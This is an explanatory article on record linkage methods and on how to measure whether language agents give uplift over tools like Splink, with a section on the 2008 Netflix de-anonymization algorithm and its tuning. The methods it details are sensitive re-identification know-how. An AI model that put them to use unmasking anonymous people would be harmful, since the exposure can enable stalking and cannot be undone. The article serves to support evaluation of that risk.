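# Measuring whether language agents link records better than established record linkage methods

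## How record linkage works: match weights, blocking and clerical review

Record linkage means finding records that refer to the same person or thing, in different files or within one. Computer scientists usually call it entity matching or entity resolution. If both files contain a reliable common number, such as a social security number, records can be linked by matching that number. Otherwise, linkage has to rely on names, dates of birth and addresses. People misspell these details, change them or leave them out, and different people can have the same ones. Statistical offices link records to find people whom a census missed or counted twice. Researchers on armed conflict link overlapping lists of victims to count the dead.

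The same reasoning applies to re-identification, which means linking a record without a name to a named person, or to another account of the same person. An AI system that did this well and cheaply would endanger privacy. A language agent, which is a language model that works through several steps with tools such as code execution or web search, can do this kind of matching. Several studies report that language models beat the older methods at it by wide margins. How much these margins mean depends a good deal on which older method the researchers ran and how carefully they set it up, and these methods take more setting up than one might expect.

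### From vital records to a statistical theory

The first known paper on record linkage dates from 1946. Its author, Halbert Dunn, compared each person's life to a book whose pages are scattered across government files. According to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022), Dunn saw bringing these records together as a logistical problem, to be solved by giving everyone a birth certificate number and keeping a central index.

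Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), had no such number. They wanted to match 34,138 births in British Columbia in 1955 to 114,471 marriages from 1946 to 1955, as a first step towards studying fertility in families with hereditary disease. About one true link in ten had a discrepancy in at least one of the six main items, so their program, on a Datatron 205 computer, weighed the items against each other. Agreement that husband and wife were both born in British Columbia counted for little, while agreement that one was born in Switzerland and the other in New Zealand counted for a great deal. The weights were base-2 logarithms of odds, so the program could add them up. Odds of 16 to 1 in favour became +4, and odds of 1,000 to 1 became about +10.

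By the team's own checks, the program found about 98.3% of the true links, and 0.7% of the links it made were spurious. The data made linking easier because each record carried two surnames, the husband's and the wife's maiden name, and nearly 80% of the coded surname pairs occurred only once in the marriage file. In a sample of 2,174 true links, spurious links from weak evidence came to 1.2% without ages and 0.23% with them.

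Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, formalized this practice in *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Their method takes a pair of records, one from each file, and compares them to see which fields agree and which disagree. Each field has two probabilities. The m-probability is the chance that the field agrees when the two records belong to the same person, and the u-probability is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. The British Ministry of Justice's guide *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes m as a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence. For month of birth, u is about 1/12, and m is 1 minus the error rate.

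A field that agrees adds log2(m/u) bits to the pair's match weight. A field that disagrees adds log2((1 − m)/(1 − u)) bits, which is normally negative, and a missing field adds nothing. The Arizona Department of Health Services' *Probabilistic Rules/Logic*, an online manual for a state registry, gives the same weights, so they are now in ordinary administrative use.

Adding the weights is valid as long as the fields are conditionally independent. Among true matches, an error in the surname must not make an error in the address more likely, and among non-matches, a chance agreement on surname must not make a chance agreement on address more likely.

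Fellegi and Sunter allow three decisions about a pair of records. The pair is a link if its match weight is above an upper threshold and a non-link if it is below a lower one. A pair between the thresholds is a possible link and goes to clerical review, where a person decides whether the records match.

### One pair in full

For example, suppose two files each list 1,000 people, and 500 people appear in both. A pair of records, one from each file, agrees on surname and birth year but disagrees on postcode.

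| Field | Outcome | m | u | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | log2(0.95/0.01) = +6.57 |
| Birth year | agrees | 0.90 | 0.02 | log2(0.90/0.02) = +5.49 |
| Postcode | disagrees | 0.80 | 0.005 | log2(0.20/0.995) = −2.31 |

The sum is about 9.7 bits, so the evidence multiplies the odds of a match by roughly 860. But the odds start very low, because only 500 of the 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 pairs between the two files are true matches. The prior odds are therefore 500 to 999,500, or about −11.0 bits. Adding the two gives −1.2 bits, which is odds of 0.43 to 1 or a probability of about 0.30, so most pairs that look like this one belong to different people.

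Some software includes the prior in the match weight, as does the Ministry of Justice's guide. Here, the term covers only the evidence from the fields.

With three fields there are only eight possible patterns, so one can work out how many pairs of each kind to expect.

| Fields that agree | Match weight | Expected true matches | Expected non-matches | Match probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 19.4 | 342 | 1 | 0.997 |
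| Surname and postcode | 10.6 | 38 | 49 | 0.44 |
| Surname and birth year | 9.7 | 85.5 | 199 | 0.30 |
| Birth year and postcode | 8.5 | 18 | 99 | 0.15 |
| One or none | below 1 | 16.5 | 999,152 | below 0.001 |

Suppose a statistical office tolerates one false link per million non-matching pairs and is willing to reject 3.3% of the true matches without review. It then links the pairs in the first row, rejects those in the last, and sends those in the middle three rows to clerks. That is about 490 pairs, including the worked example. A clerk may find a middle name, a former address or a spouse that shows whether the records belong to the same person, though clerks also make mistakes.

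Reviewing the pairs in this middle region costs money, and much of the field's history consists of attempts to shrink the region. Winkler, in *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (2006), reports that computer matching for the 1990 United States census reduced the staff needed for clerical work and field follow-up from an estimated 3,000 people over three months to 200 people over six weeks. Those 200 were still needed because a small proportion of forms lacked both first name and age.

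Fellegi and Sunter also allow an office to remove the middle region by setting the two thresholds equal. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes such a system for prison, probation and court records, which treats every pair of records above a set probability as belonging to the same person.

### What the optimality theorem promises

Fellegi and Sunter proved that, of all rules that keep within set limits on false links and missed matches, this one leaves the fewest pairs undecided. It ranks all agreement patterns from the highest ratio of m to u to the lowest, links from the top until it reaches the limit on false links, and rejects from the bottom until it reaches the limit on missed matches. The proof is that a rival rule that links a pattern further down the list must give up one further up to stay within the same limit on false links, and the pattern further up contains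 more true matches per false link.

The proof does not use the prior odds, because both error levels are conditional. One is a share of the non-matches, and the other is a share of the matches. This simplifies the mathematics but can mislead in practice, because even a low false-link level can produce more false links than there are true matches. In the example, a level of one in a thousand would let through about 1,000 false links against 500 true matches.

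More important for comparisons with language models, the theorem ranks only rules that use the same agreement pattern. The pattern records two different postcodes only as a disagreement. It leaves out, for example, that the first address is a student residence and the second a family home in the same city. A clerk or a language model could use that information, so the theorem does not rule out either one linking the same records more accurately than the best Fellegi-Sunter rule.

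The theorem takes m and u as known and does not require the fields to be independent. People who apply it assume independence because they would otherwise have to estimate a separate probability for every agreement pattern, and with many fields there are far too many patterns. The assumption often fails. If 100 pairs of siblings who live together appear in both files of the example, they can produce up to 200 non-matching pairs with the same surname and postcode, whereas independence predicts about 50 in the whole comparison. Newcombe and colleagues had already encountered this problem with two brothers who married two sisters.

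Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage is "quite robust against departures from independence" when the files hold enough identifying information. Later work roughly supports this. Binette and Steorts cite a 2019 study by Xu and colleagues, in which models that allow for dependence improved accuracy when the fields discriminated poorly and made little difference when they discriminated well. Names and full dates of birth discriminate well, but a nameless record may contain only an occupation, an employer and a rough location, which discriminate less well and are correlated. The independence assumption therefore probably does the most harm in re-identification.

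### Estimating the weights without labelled pairs

The example assumed values for m and u. With real files, analysts must estimate them, usually without any pairs whose true status is known. Fellegi and Sunter proposed two methods. One combines the frequencies of names in the population with prior knowledge of error rates. The other counts how often three fields agree, separately and together, and solves seven equations for seven unknowns. In the late 1980s, William Winkler and Matthew Jaro independently replaced these equations with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which remains the usual choice.

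The algorithm begins with rough guesses for m, u and the share of pairs that match. From these it computes a match probability for every pair, as above. It then counts each pair as part match and part non-match, so the worked pair counts as 0.30 of a match and 0.70 of a non-match. The new m for surname is the sum of the match fractions over all pairs whose surnames agree, divided by the sum over all pairs. The new values of m and u give new probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the values stop changing. The true values stay the same when updated. In the example, pairs whose surnames agree account for 475 of the 500 expected matches, so the new m is 475/500, or 0.95, the same value used to compute the probabilities.

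The algorithm finds the two groups of pairs that best account for the patterns, but these may not be the matches and the non-matches. If a file contains many members of the same households, one group may be pairs of family members. Winkler advises running the algorithm on a set of pairs in which more than 5% are matches. In the example, 0.05% are matches. A common remedy is to estimate u from randomly drawn pairs, nearly all of which are non-matches, and use the algorithm to estimate only m.

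In simulations of fastLink, a widely used package for the statistical language R, a much larger share of links were false when few records had a counterpart. Enamorado, Fifield and Imai, in their *Supplementary Appendix for the Simulation Studies* (2018), merged a file of 1,000 records with one of 100,000. The text fields contained misspellings, and 5% of the values were missing in every field except year of birth. They accepted links with a match probability of at least 0.75. When 80% of the smaller file had a true match in the larger one, 0.4% of the links were false. When only 20% had a true match, 27% were false, but the package estimated 9%. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 reduced the false links to 13% and the estimate to 0.2%, a proportionally larger underestimate. In the same simulations, models that allow for dependence between fields estimated parameters more accurately when the overlap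 between files was small.

The matchable share, which varied here, is the fraction of query records that have a true match in the set being searched. A method that performs well at one matchable share can perform badly at another, even with the same settings.

### Rare values, misspellings and one-to-one links

A u of 0.01 for surname is an average over common and rare names. Newcombe's team already improved on this kind of average by weighting each value according to its frequency. If a value occurs with frequency p, two unrelated records both have it with probability of about p squared, while two records of the same person both have it with probability of about p, so agreement on that value is worth −log2 p bits. Agreement on a birthplace is therefore worth 1 bit if half the population shares it and 10 bits if one person in 1,024 does.

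Apply this to the worked pair. If the common surname belongs to one person in 10,000, agreement on it is worth 13.2 bits instead of 6.6, and the match probability rises from 0.30 to 0.98. A baseline without this adjustment sends the pair to a clerk, or loses it, when the evidence for a link is strong. (The re-identification of Netflix subscribers in 2008 used the same idea, with little-watched films in the place of rare surnames.)

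Misspellings can make the names in a true match disagree. In the St Louis part of one census application that Winkler describes, 25% of first names and 15% of last names did not agree letter for letter among true matches. A string comparator handles this by replacing the yes-or-no comparison with a score between 0 and 1. The usual one in record linkage, Jaro-Winkler, counts the letters two strings have in common, subtracts for letters out of order, and adds for agreement at the beginning. "Shackleford" and "Shackelford" score 0.982, "Massey" and "Massie" 0.933, and "Jones" and "Johnson" 0.832. The analyst then divides the scale into levels, such as full agreement, partial agreement and disagreement, and gives each level its own m and u.

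Choosing the cut-points requires judgment. With fastLink's default cut-points of 0.94 and 0.88, "Massey" and "Massie" agree partially, but with an upper cut-point of 0.90 they agree fully. The comparator cannot handle some differences at all. It gives "Jon" and "Jan" a score of 0, and it cannot match "Bill" to "William" without a table of nicknames.

The steps above treat each pair separately, but pairs are not independent. A birth cannot result from two marriages, and a census record should match at most one record in a follow-up survey. Winkler describes a household listed in one file as husband, wife, daughter and son, and in another as wife, daughter and son. A greedy procedure that takes the records in order and gives each the best partner still available can match husband to wife, wife to daughter and daughter to son. Jaro instead chose all the links at once, maximizing the sum of their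 weights while using each record at most once. When each file contains each person only once, this constraint adds information, so a comparison of linkage methods is unfair if only one of them can use it.

### Blocking and what it loses

The number of possible pairs is the product of the two file sizes. *Record Linkage* (Koumarianos, Lefebvre and Malherbe, 2024), an overview from the French statistical office INSEE, gives the example of two files of 60,000 lines, which make 3.6 billion pairs. Blocking avoids comparing them all by restricting the comparison to pairs that share some easily checked feature. Every other pair counts as a non-link without being examined.

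If the analyst in the example blocks on birth year, and there are 50 equally common birth years, each year holds 20 records from each file. That makes 400 pairs per year and 20,000 in total, a fiftieth of the number without blocking. But m for birth year is 0.90, so 10% of the true matches disagree on it. Blocking removes those 50 matches before scoring starts, so no later step can raise recall above 90%.

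Blocking on birth year also changes both the field's weight and the prior. Every pair within a block agrees on birth year, whether or not it is a match, so m and u are both 1 and the field's weight is log2(1) = 0. The prior now includes the evidence from birth year, and rises from −11.0 bits to about −5.4 (450 matches among 20,000 pairs). The worked pair gets 6.57 − 2.31 bits from surname and postcode, and its match probability is still about 0.30. An analyst who uses the new prior but still adds 5.49 bits for birth year counts the same evidence twice and gets 0.95, which turns a doubtful pair into a confident link.

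The standard way to recover the lost matches is to run a second pass with another key. Blocking on postcode adds about 5,400 pairs and recovers 40 of the 50 lost matches, since m for postcode is 0.80. Winkler mentions perhaps ten passes in classical practice. Newcombe and colleagues blocked on Soundex, a phonetic code of one letter and three digits that is the same for many spelling variants of a surname. They lost 1.6% of the links because the codes differed. They calculated that two more arrangements of the files would have reduced this to about 0.16%, but decided that the improvement did not justify the computer time.

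Newer systems also use blocking, though their designers sometimes call it retrieval or candidate search. A language model given a shortlist of ten candidates can pick the true match only if it is on the list. A fair comparison with a statistical method therefore requires knowing whether both worked from the same list.

### Measuring accuracy

The share of pairs classified correctly is a poor measure here, because a program that links nothing would still classify about 99.95% of the pairs in the example correctly. Analysts therefore use precision and recall, which leave out correct non-links. Precision is the fraction of returned matches that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true matches that the method finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

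The table of patterns shows how they trade off as the threshold for linking comes down.

| Patterns linked | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fields agree | 99.7% | 68.4% | 0.81 |
| The same, plus surname and postcode | 88.4% | 76.0% | 0.82 |
| The same, plus surname and birth year | 65.2% | 93.1% | 0.77 |

The first two rows have nearly the same F1, but the first threshold produces one false link and the second about 50. Koumarianos and colleagues say the intended use should determine the balance between false and missed links. A statistician who wants an unbiased sample may accept the second threshold, but the difference matters much more to someone trying to identify who wrote something, and to the people wrongly accused of writing it.

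Recall at fixed precision avoids the difficulty. The evaluator sets the threshold so that a stated fraction of the returned matches, say 90%, is correct, and reports the recall at that threshold. In the example, recall is 68%, provided that pairs with the same pattern are all accepted or all rejected. The measure requires a confidence score for every proposed match, and it rewards abstention, which means declining to name a match when the evidence is too weak.

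Many evaluations do not let a method leave a record unlinked. *EnsembleLink* (2026), which introduces a matcher built on pre-trained language models, scores every method on its single best guess for each query, so precision, recall and F1 are all equal. This is reasonable when every query has a match in the file being searched, but in the example half of the 1,000 records have none. A method that must link every record would make at least 500 false links, so its precision could not exceed 50%.

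### What the established methods are today

The established method for linking files with tidy fields and no labelled pairs is the Fellegi-Sunter model with expectation-maximisation, usually run in fastLink or Splink. The Ministry of Justice wrote Splink because fastLink, the best package its team could find, was too slow for millions of records. The ministry's *Splink* (2021) describes software that runs the same mathematical model as fastLink on a distributed computing system and adjusts for how often values occur. Splink was more accurate than the ministry's earlier rules on data that clerks had labelled.

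Splink has since spread well beyond the ministry. The Ministry of Justice's *Feature Updates* reports over 8 million downloads, more than 100 million records in a single job, and no change in the statistical method between versions 3 and 4. In a later post, the Ministry of Justice (2026) says that getting Splink to run once is the easy part, and explains how it runs the software as a weekly pipeline across several datasets.

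*The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) simulates the register-based census that Germany plans for 2031. It uses Splink 5.0.0 because the federal statistical office also uses Splink, and it further justifies the choice on the grounds that variants of the Fellegi-Sunter model still generally perform best in comparisons. The simulation first links records that agree exactly on the core fields, then applies Splink to the rest, with Jaro-Winkler levels for names and place of birth. Where the files contain no duplicates, it keeps at most one link per record. It repeats this process for 1,458 scenarios.

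That judgment deserves some caution. The Ministry of Justice's team thought in 2021 that more sophisticated models would probably be modestly more accurate, but preferred the older one because they could explain it to the people who use the data. Koumarianos and colleagues find that hand-written rules adapted to the data do as well as the probabilistic method and need far less computing. Binette and Steorts, however, cite several studies in which probabilistic methods consistently beat rules. The most likely explanation is that the rules in those studies were less carefully prepared than the ones at INSEE.

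Comparing records only field by field also appears to miss useful information. In *Large Scale Record Linkage in the Presence of Missing Data* (2021), Ranbaduge, Christen and Schnell add relationships between records, such as a shared address or household. They report that this produces substantially better links than several baselines, including the probabilistic one, when values are missing.

If some pairs have been labelled as matches or non-matches, a supervised matcher can learn from them how to combine the similarity scores, typically with logistic regression, random forests or support vector machines. Koumarianos and colleagues doubt that such methods have proved useful for official files, which have few fields and very few matches among a huge number of pairs. The methods are better suited to product catalogues and bibliographies, where the fields contain long and irregular text.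 For such text one can also fine-tune a language model, that is, continue training an existing model on labelled pairs written out as text until it can classify new pairs. Fine-tuned models now count among the older methods, so a study that compares a new agent only with fastLink on messy text omits a strong competitor. The packages fuzzylink and EnsembleLink try to avoid labelling by hand. In fuzzylink, a large language model labels a selection of pairs, and an ordinary classifier learns from those labels.

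Some implementation choices affect linkage results more than others. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) runs Splink and fastLink on North Carolina voter records with five blocking keys, which together capture the true record for nearly every query. Lowering Splink's cut-point for full agreement on names from 0.94 to 0.90 changed its F1 by at most 0.1 percentage points among voters who had moved house. But the study ran fastLink only after making three corrections to the estimation procedure in the current release, so a researcher who uses that release unmodified is testing a weaker version of fastLink.

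Both packages also need fields to compare. A forum post or an interview transcript has no fields until somebody decides what to extract from it, and that decision limits how well the older method can do.

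## What uplift means in a dangerous-capability evaluation

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model would help someone do serious harm. A high test score doesn't show this, because the same person might have done just as well without the model. Evaluators therefore try to measure uplift, the difference between what people achieve with the model and what they would achieve with the best means already available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) lists those means as open-source documents, search engines and commodity software. For record linkage, Splink and fastLink should be included because anyone can download them for free.

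*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support, and because different research communities use it for different questions. Uplift can be zero, or negative if people trust a model that is wrong.

### Capability scores, risk and beaten algorithms

A capability score describes what a model can do but doesn't compare the model with anything else a person could use. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a model passed the threshold for expert-level instruction on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics alike, but its uplift differed a good deal between them. Similarly, an agent that finds 90% of the true matches between two files provides no uplift in accuracy if Splink also finds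 90%.

Risk depends not only on uplift but also on how many people want to do the harm, what else they would need, and who might stop them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future trial in which language models made novices five times as successful at laboratory work. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

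Beating one algorithm shows uplift only if that algorithm, as the researchers ran it, was the best method available. For example, an agent that beats a Fellegi-Sunter model run without the adjustment for common and rare names might not beat the same model run with it.

### Accuracy, reach and labour

Studies of linkage tend to conflate three claims about what an agent adds. The first is accuracy, meaning that the agent links more records correctly than the older method when both have the same evidence. The second is reach, meaning that the agent can use data that the older method cannot, such as free text. The third is labour, meaning that the agent gets the same result with less work or less skill.

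Reach is the hardest to establish. Suppose an agent links forum posts to named profiles, and Splink gets only three fields that a simple program extracted from the same posts. The agent will probably do better. But if a patient person could have read the posts and filled in twenty fields, and Splink would then have done as well as the agent, the agent has mainly saved that person's reading time, and the apparent gain in reach is mostly a saving of labour. That saving is useful, but it doesn't show whether language models weigh evidence better than match weights do.

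An agent can save a great deal of labour without linking records more accurately than existing methods. For example, suppose two membership lists have 500 people in common and can be linked in three ways.

| Who links the lists | True matches found | Precision | Working time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist with Splink | 400 of 500 | 90% | 24 hours | $2,400 |
| Novice with a spreadsheet | 150 of 500 | 90% | 8 hours | $160 |
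| Novice with an agent that runs Splink | 400 of 500 | 90% | 30 minutes | $24 |

The agent runs the same software on the same fields as the specialist and returns the same links, so it improves neither accuracy nor reach. But it does the work at a hundredth of the cost and without a specialist. A benchmark that compared only precision and recall would show a tie, and a reader might conclude that the agent was harmless.

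The same agent finds 250 more matches than the novice's spreadsheet. Both comparisons are valid because uplift depends on who uses the agent. An organisation that already employs a specialist gains only time and money, while someone who could never have hired one gains the ability to link the lists properly. An evaluator therefore has to decide whose uplift to measure before choosing a baseline.

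### What biology trials found

The best-developed precedent is in biology, where researchers have run trials comparing people who use a language model with people who don't. The second group usually has only internet access. Anthropic, which has run several such trials, argues that the right comparison is the most easily accessible alternative.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial. Half of 50 biology experts and half of 50 students had only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which group they came from. With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not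 refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so it is unclear whether expertise or the lack of refusals explains the experts' larger gain.

That trial tested written answers, and people who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave a three-day practical task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a laboratory of this kind. On the first attempt, three of the five people with a model finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This is very weak evidence, because if four successes fell at random among the ten people, a gap at least that large in the model's favour would occur about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck. The totals after a second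 attempt are inconsistent too, since the paper reports three successes in the control group, but one on the first attempt and one more on the second make two.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger trial. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, and assessors did not know who had used what. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

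Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the control group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that people with models succeeded on a typical task at 1.42 times the control rate, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. In one task, people with models also succeeded about six days sooner, a gain in labour that the main result does not measure.

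A benchmark alone would have suggested more uplift than the trial found. METR (2026), in a post by one of the researchers on the trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. People in the trial could use o3 and still mostly failed, partly because the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial measured the uplift from mid-2025 models, and a repeat with current ones could well find more.

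Uplift was already large on tasks that people do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models, and 47 with science and programming backgrounds each worked in one condition. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A few participants found some of the test questions online, so the team ended data collection early on one question set.

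In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the measured uplift also depended heavily on the comparison. Novices with models showed a fourfold gain over novices with only the internet. They showed a modest gain over experts with only the internet, scoring higher on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. They often scored lower than the models working alone, so the human contribution on those problems was negative.

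Record linkage is also done at a computer, so this trial is a closer precedent than the laboratory ones. It suggests testing the agent both alone and with a human user, because an unskilled user can make the agent look less capable than it is. "Internet only" is a vaguer condition for linkage than for biology. A novice can download Splink in a minute but may not get it to produce sensible links in a week, so the uplift would depend heavily on how much help the control group received.

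### The marginal-risk argument

Uplift matters to policy through an argument about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, break the analysis into six steps. They wrote about models whose weights anyone can download, but the steps apply equally well to a linkage agent. As premises, they would run roughly as follows:

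1. A particular kind of person, with particular resources, could use the agent to do a particular harm, such as a stalker finding out who owns an anonymous account.
2. Such people already succeed at some rate without the agent.
3. Existing defences, such as privacy law and the removal of identifying details before publication, already stop some of them.
4. With the agent, more of them succeed in spite of those defences.
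5. Defenders cannot easily remove the increase by adapting, for example by publishing less detail.
6. The first five premises hold under stated assumptions about how capable and how cheap the models will become.

A study showing that an agent links test records better than an older algorithm supports part of the fourth premise. It does not show whether real people would succeed more often, or address the other five premises. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their steps and found that six were incomplete, though they add that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

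An agent that links files only as well as Splink can still add risk if it makes the linking easier or cheaper. People overlook this when they use the argument to dismiss a danger because Splink can already link the files. One of Kapoor and colleagues' own examples is sexual images made by altering photographs of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but the team still judged the marginal risk considerable, partly because the new models made them much easier for non-experts to produce.

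For the membership lists, $24,000 would pay for the specialist to link ten pairs and find 4,000 true matches, or for the agent to link a thousand pairs and find 400,000. If the agent also found 82% of the matches in each pair instead of 80%, it would add 100 matches across ten pairs. A study that reported only those two percentage points would miss nearly all of the change, which comes from the lower cost. At 90% precision, the 400,000 true matches would also come with about 44,000 false ones, many of which could point to the wrong person.

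Cheaper linkage also makes new uses worthwhile. The cost per true match falls from $6 to 6 cents, so anyone who values a match at a dollar now has a reason to look for one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) accounts for this in its risk estimate by combining the time it takes to cause a harm with people's willingness to spend that time. The argument from cost assumes that cost was what held people back. If people have no data to link, or fear prosecution, a hundredfold fall in price changes much less. OpenAI similarly concluded from its 2024 trial that something other than access to information was probably limiting bioterrorism, which remained rare even though dangerous biological information was already easy to find online.

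*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline for each new one could let total risk grow without limit. If ten successive agents each found 10% more matches than the method before, no single release would look alarming, but the tenth would find about 2.6 times as many as the original method.

Fixing the baseline at a past date avoids this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, measures help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. For record linkage, a 2021 baseline would be demanding because it would include fastLink and Splink. It would also keep later language models out of the control group, where they would hide the uplift evaluators want to measure.

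### Re-identification in current safety frameworks

OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for re-identification or surveillance in their frameworks for severe risks. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its second list, of capabilities that need more research, covers long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

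OpenAI's criteria help explain the omission. It tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Re-identification would meet several of these. Evaluators can measure it, and nobody can undo the disclosure once a stalker has learned a name. It could also count as new, because OpenAI asks whether someone could already achieve the outcome at the same scale and cost, so making it a hundred times cheaper might qualify even with no gain in accuracy. But re-identification usually falls short on severity, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It usually harms people one at a time, and only an unusual case, such as a government unmasking dissidents in large numbers, would come near that level.

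The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Anthropic says its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns. Those may well restrict surveillance, but restricting what customers do doesn't measure a model's capabilities.

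Developers or governments may still test for re-identification despite the gap at these two companies. Developers can report such tests in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, without setting a threshold, and government evaluators can run their own. Frameworks also change. In an announcement updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) describes new "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

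Even with a threshold, evaluators would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting its limits for weapons and cyberattacks at "material uplift" without defining "material". For re-identification, the definition would need at least two numbers: how many more people an agent identifies correctly at a given precision, and how much less it costs to identify them.

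## The Netflix Prize ratings: an algorithm of 2008 against agents with code

In October 2006 Netflix, then an online DVD rental service, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. The data included only each subscriber's ratings, from one to five stars, and their dates. Netflix assured contestants that even people who knew all their ratings probably couldn't reliably find their own records, because it had released less than a tenth of its data and had altered some of what it released.

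In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) found that a few ratings are usually enough to identify one subscriber's record. Researchers still compare language agents with the paper's algorithm on the original ratings, and with an adapted version on forum posts.

### How the 2008 algorithm scores a record

The algorithm starts from a trace, meaning a few films that the target has rated, with approximate stars and dates. It compares the trace with every record in the data and gives each record a score. For every film in the trace that also appears in the record, the score rises by

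weight × (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30)),

where r is the difference between the two ratings in stars and d is the difference between the two dates in days. A film that agrees exactly on both adds twice its weight, and a film that is one star and 14 days off adds 1.14 times its weight. (The formula as printed lacks the minus signs, but the method makes sense only with them.)

The weight is 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated the film, so a film with 100 raters counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. Newcombe's frequency weights would favour rare films more strongly, giving 12.2 bits for sharing the rarer film and 2.3 bits for sharing the common one, a ratio of 5.4. In a retrospective, *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets: a decade later*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) trace their central insight back to Newcombe and to Fellegi and Sunter.

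Once every record has a score, the algorithm subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores. If the result is below 1.5, it declares no match. It can therefore fail either because a wrong record comes first or because the right record comes first by too little. The test protects against naming someone when the target isn't in the data. In a longer version of the paper, *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) note that an attacker who knows the target is in the data can skip the test.

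Unlike a match weight, the score cannot be lowered by evidence against a candidate. A film that is missing from a record adds nothing, and a film with the right stars but a date four years off still adds half its maximum. The algorithm therefore tolerates traces in which some films are wrong, but when the trace is fairly accurate, it ignores good evidence against a candidate.

Narayanan and Shmatikov chose the constants 1.5 and 30 because these values gave the best results in experiments on the Netflix data. They say in a footnote that anyone using the algorithm on other data must find new values by trial and error. They defend the tuning by arguing that a real attacker would have done the same. That seems right, because anyone who holds the data can make practice traces from it and see which settings recover the right records.

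### What it achieved on the full data

Narayanan and Shmatikov measured success by drawing subscribers at random, building a trace from each one's record, adding errors to the trace, and checking whether the algorithm found the record among all 480,189.

| What the trace contains | Records identified |
|---|---|
| Eight films, two of them possibly wrong, dates within 14 days | 99% |
| Two films, dates within 3 days | 68% |
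| Eight films outside the 500 most rated, two of them possibly wrong, no dates | 84% |

The restriction to less popular films in the last row excludes few people, since 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the top 500. The 3 and 14 days in the table are the maximum errors in the trace's dates. In both cases the score falls off smoothly on a scale of 30 days, with no cut-off at 3 or 14 days.

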